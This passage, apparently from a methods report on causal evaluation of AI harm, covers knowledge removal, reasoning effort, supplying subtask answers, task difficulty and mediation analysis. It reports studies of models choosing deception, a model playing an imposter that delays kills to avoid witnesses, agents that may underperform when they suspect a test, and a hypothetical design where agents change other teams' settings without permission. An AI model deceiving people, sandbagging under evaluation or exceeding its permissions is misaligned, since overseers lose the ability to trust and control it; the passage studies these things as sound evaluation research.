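An evaluator can also lower capability, either by filtering a subject out of the training data or by "unlearning" it afterwards. The removal has to be thorough, or the model may still use knowledge it appears to have lost. *DETER* (2026) filtered a subject out of the training data and also suppressed the model's learning of it during pretraining. Fine-tuning then restored the knowledge much less easily than it did after filtering alone or after unlearning. *DETER* did not measure whether the models behaved less harmfully.

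Removing knowledge may also make a model worse at recognising harm. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that its filtered model was probably ignorant of considerations about harmful actions, because it had seen little or nothing about how AI behaves when the stakes are high. A model trained without material on network security might commit less sabotage because it lacks the skill, or more because it fails to recognise dangerous commands. A suitable control would remove an equal amount of technical material on a subject that has no use in the harmful task. The evaluator should also count attempts separately from completed harm.

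### Changing the reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Changing it leaves the weights and the task unchanged, so an evaluator can randomise it for each run.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) varied how long models reasoned about dilemmas where honesty means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. Six open models either answered at once or first reasoned for a set number of sentences (1, 4, 16 or 64). Without reasoning, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. They did so more often after reasoning, and generally more often the longer they reasoned.

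Better arguments do not seem to fully explain why models become more honest after reasoning. Yuan and colleagues had another model predict Gemma-3-27B's decisions from its reasoning, with the decisions themselves removed. It correctly predicted 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, no better than chance. Deceptive answers were also less stable, and often became honest when the researchers reworded the question or sampled another answer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning moves a model towards its more stable answer, which is usually the honest one. In some cases, just asking the model to reason made it favour honesty before it had written any reasoning. So when a model becomes more honest after longer reasoning, competence may not be the cause.

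Two smaller experiments found that effort can change behaviour substantially. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a profit mandate made OpenAI's o4-mini about 20 points more permissive at low and default effort but only 3 points more permissive at high effort. This result is preliminary, with ten trials per condition. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played an imposter who tries to kill the other players without being caught. High effort reduced its win rate from 58% to 21% over 24 matches because it kept postponing kills until there were no witnesses. More reasoning made the model more cautious and less successful, so an evaluator cannot assume that higher effort means higher competence. Higher effort does not always reduce harm either. In the earlier study of coding agents in the physical world, attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often at high effort.

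Prompts and trained effort settings also change reasoning in different ways. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) compared answers after equal amounts of reasoning. A prompt that announced a length limit shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning by 12–17%, but the length barely depended on the limit announced. Accuracy at a given stopping point did not improve consistently. Asking for a concise, early answer raised accuracy at 512 tokens by 3.8 points on one test, partly because the model finished sooner and partly because its unfinished reasoning was better.

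In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the trained low and medium effort settings were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. At a limit of 512 tokens, most of this advantage came from lower-effort runs having already finished. High effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish. Carlon and colleagues caution that they did not compare prompts with effort settings causally, and their questions involved no conflict with safety. But their results show that a higher effort setting can reduce competence when run length is tightly limited.

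They also replaced a model's reasoning with equally long reasoning from another question, a control that would suit a safety evaluation. Accuracy fell by about 18 points in both models they tested. If irrelevant reasoning changed harmful behaviour as much as relevant reasoning did, better task performance could not explain the change. Irrelevant reasoning might also make a model suspect a test, so the evaluator should measure evaluation awareness in both groups.

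### Supplying the answer to a subtask

Instead of helping an agent with a subtask, the evaluator can simply give it the answer. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this with 12 models that process images and video as well as text. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 subtasks and mapped which subtasks depend on which. For each model, they then measured

P(success on the final task | do(earlier answers = a)),

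where "do" means that the researchers set the earlier answers themselves, and a is either correct, incorrect or not supplied.

On higher-level reasoning tasks, giving the models correct answers to the earlier steps raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%, so many failures on these tasks began in those steps. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72% to 75% of the errors remained, which suggests that the models lacked the skill needed for the final step. A single answer sometimes made a large difference, raising accuracy on one task from 27% to 65%.

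On the higher-level reasoning tasks, even incorrect answers improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 models, perhaps because a wrong answer still shows what kind of step the task requires. Supplying an answer therefore changes more than whether the model gets the subtask right.

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy, but their method could also measure harm. Suppose an agent does harm in 12% of runs with no help, 18% with a working tool setup and 15% with an equally detailed setup for a tool it does not need. Then 3 points of the 6-point rise come from receiving any help at all, and the other 3 come from having the right setup. An evaluator who compared only the first two groups would attribute all 6 points to success at the subtask.

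### Why task difficulty is not capability

Task difficulty is easier to vary than capability, and both affect whether a model succeeds. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of who can contact whom, with 3 to 80 people in each, and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. Some lists had a missing link, and after the model answered, the researchers asked a shorter question about that link. If the model got the long question wrong but the short one right, they counted this as deceptive behaviour, because the model seemed to know the truth.

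This behaviour began at 20 people in stronger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and at 5 people in the weaker phi-4. In weaker models, it became less common again on very hard questions.

Honest mistakes can produce the same pattern. Suppose that a model either works out the answer or guesses between yes and no:

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5 × σ(θ − b),

where θ is capability, b is difficulty and σ is the S-shaped function from the educational-testing model. Let the weak model have θ = 0 and the strong one θ = 4, and let the short question be 4 units easier than the long one. If the two answers are otherwise independent, the share of "deceptive" cases is:

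| Difficulty of the long question | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 2% |
| 5 | 32% | 36% |
| 9 | 25% | 32% |

The behaviour starts later in the strong model and declines in the weak model on the hardest questions, although neither model ever deceives anyone.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score alone cannot distinguish deception from a lack of ability. They therefore add a second score, which measures whether a model does better when the chain is complete than when a link is missing. Random guessing would not create this difference, and models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. But a model that loses track of a long chain and treats it as complete would score high on both without believing that its answer is false.

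Even with a perfect measure of deception, changing difficulty would not be the same as changing capability. In the formula, reducing b by one unit raises the chance of success as much as raising θ by one unit, but the two changes can affect harm differently. A harder task gives an agent more reason to cheat, whereas greater capability may help it throughout the run, including in noticing or hiding a harmful option. A stronger model on hard tasks and a weaker model on easy tasks may therefore have the same pass rate but do different amounts of harm.

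### How much of an upgrade's effect passes through capability?

When a developer upgrades a model through training, harm may change because the model is more capable or because the training taught it new habits. Mediation analysis divides the total effect between these routes. The formulas are the same as for the tool documentation, with Z now 1 for the upgraded model and 0 for the original. The indirect effect, E[Y(1, C(1)) − Y(1, C(0))], passes through capability, and the direct effect, E[Y(1, C(0)) − Y(0, C(0))], includes all other routes. Both contain Y(1, C(0)), the harm the upgraded model would do if it had the original model's checkpoint result. Nobody can observe that harm in a run where the upgrade changes the checkpoint result.

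Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns runs to the two models. The upgrade raises the pass rate from 40% to 60% and the harm rate from 10% to 16%. Within each model, passing runs do harm 20 percentage points more often than failing runs. If passing causes the whole gap, the indirect effect is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points and the direct effect is 2. But if easier tasks cause most of the gap and passing adds only 5 points, the indirect effect is 1 point and the direct effect is 5. The evaluator cannot tell which is right by randomising the upgrade, because that does not randomise which runs pass.

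The usual solution is to assume "sequential ignorability", which means that the upgrade is assigned at random and that, among runs of the same model that match on characteristics measured beforehand, passing is also as good as random. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) explain in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that researchers cannot test this assumption directly, even in a randomised experiment, so they need to examine how much their results depend on it.

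Another problem arises if the upgrade changes something else that affects both capability and harm, which *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) calls a treatment-induced confounder. For example, the upgrade might make an agent more aware of being tested, which could make it underperform at the checkpoint and avoid harmful behaviour. Adjusting for awareness would remove part of the upgrade's effect, but ignoring it would leave the comparison between passing and failing runs confounded.

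In 2013, Kosuke Imai, Dustin Tingley and Teppei Yamamoto proposed a better approach called the parallel design, which randomly divides the cases between two experiments. The first randomises only the upgrade and gives its total effect. The second randomises both the upgrade and the checkpoint result. Comparing the two models at the same checkpoint result in the second experiment gives the direct effect, and subtracting this from the total effect gives the indirect effect.

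The subtraction requires two assumptions. First, a result that the evaluator sets must have the same consequences as one the agent reaches by itself. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) warns that otherwise the two experiments effectively study different mediators. Second, the upgrade's direct effect in each run must be the same whether the run passes or fails. The evaluator can check whether this holds on average, but that check would miss opposite violations that cancel out across runs.

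### An example design

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether skill at setting up a tool makes agents more likely to change other teams' settings without permission. The evaluator makes 20 copies of each of three open models and trains ten of each, chosen at random, on correct demonstrations of setting up the tool. The other ten receive the placebo, an equal number of correct demonstrations for an unrelated tool, in the same format and tone. Neither set mentions permissions or other teams' settings. Every copy has its own training seed and its own random sample of demonstrations, so a quirk of one training run will not look like an effect of the skill.

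The evaluator measures the skill on practice tasks that offer no opportunity for harm. They also test general knowledge and instruction-following to check that the two groups differ in little else.

Each copy then completes 400 runs on new tasks. In 200 of them, chosen at random, the agent sets up the tool itself. In another 100 it receives a working setup, and in the remaining 100 it receives a broken one, with the same neutral message in both cases. Every run continues on a live system, which logs attempted and completed changes to other teams' settings. The harm score comes from this log, so it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

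The invented results for completed harm are:

| | Placebo copies | Skill copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sets up the tool correctly | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Harm when the agent does the setup | 9% | 13% | +4 points |
| Harm with a working setup supplied | 15% | 16% | +1 point |
| Harm with a broken setup supplied | 5% | 6% | +1 point |

The training raises harm by 4 points in total, of which 1 point is a direct effect that remains when the setup is held fixed and 3 points come from more frequent success at the setup. The 3 points match the result from supplying setups, since a working setup raises harm by 10 points and the training makes a correct one 30 points more common (0.3 × 10 = 3). Because of the direct effect, using the training as an instrument would put the effect of a working setup at 4/30 ≈ 0.13 instead of 0.10.

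The evaluator should calculate uncertainty from the 60 copies, comparing copies of the same original model, because the training was assigned to copies rather than runs. If the true harm rates of similarly trained copies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the total effect is about 1 point. Ten times as many runs per copy would reduce it only to about 0.8. The estimate of the indirect effect is more precise if each copy's general tendency to do harm is the same in both kinds of run, because the subtraction then removes that tendency. Its 95% interval would be about 1.4 to 4.6 points. Since there are only three original models, these intervals do not account for how the effect might differ in a fourth.

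To test whether a supplied setup is equivalent to the agent's own, the evaluator can save the files from successful setups and start new runs of the same copies from them. If these runs have a different harm rate from the uninterrupted runs, doing the setup affects later behaviour in some way other than through the files it produces. If a working setup had raised harm by 10 points in the placebo copies but 20 in the skill copies, the direct effect would depend on whether the setup worked. The evaluator should then report the total effect and the harm rate in each group, without dividing the total into direct and indirect parts.
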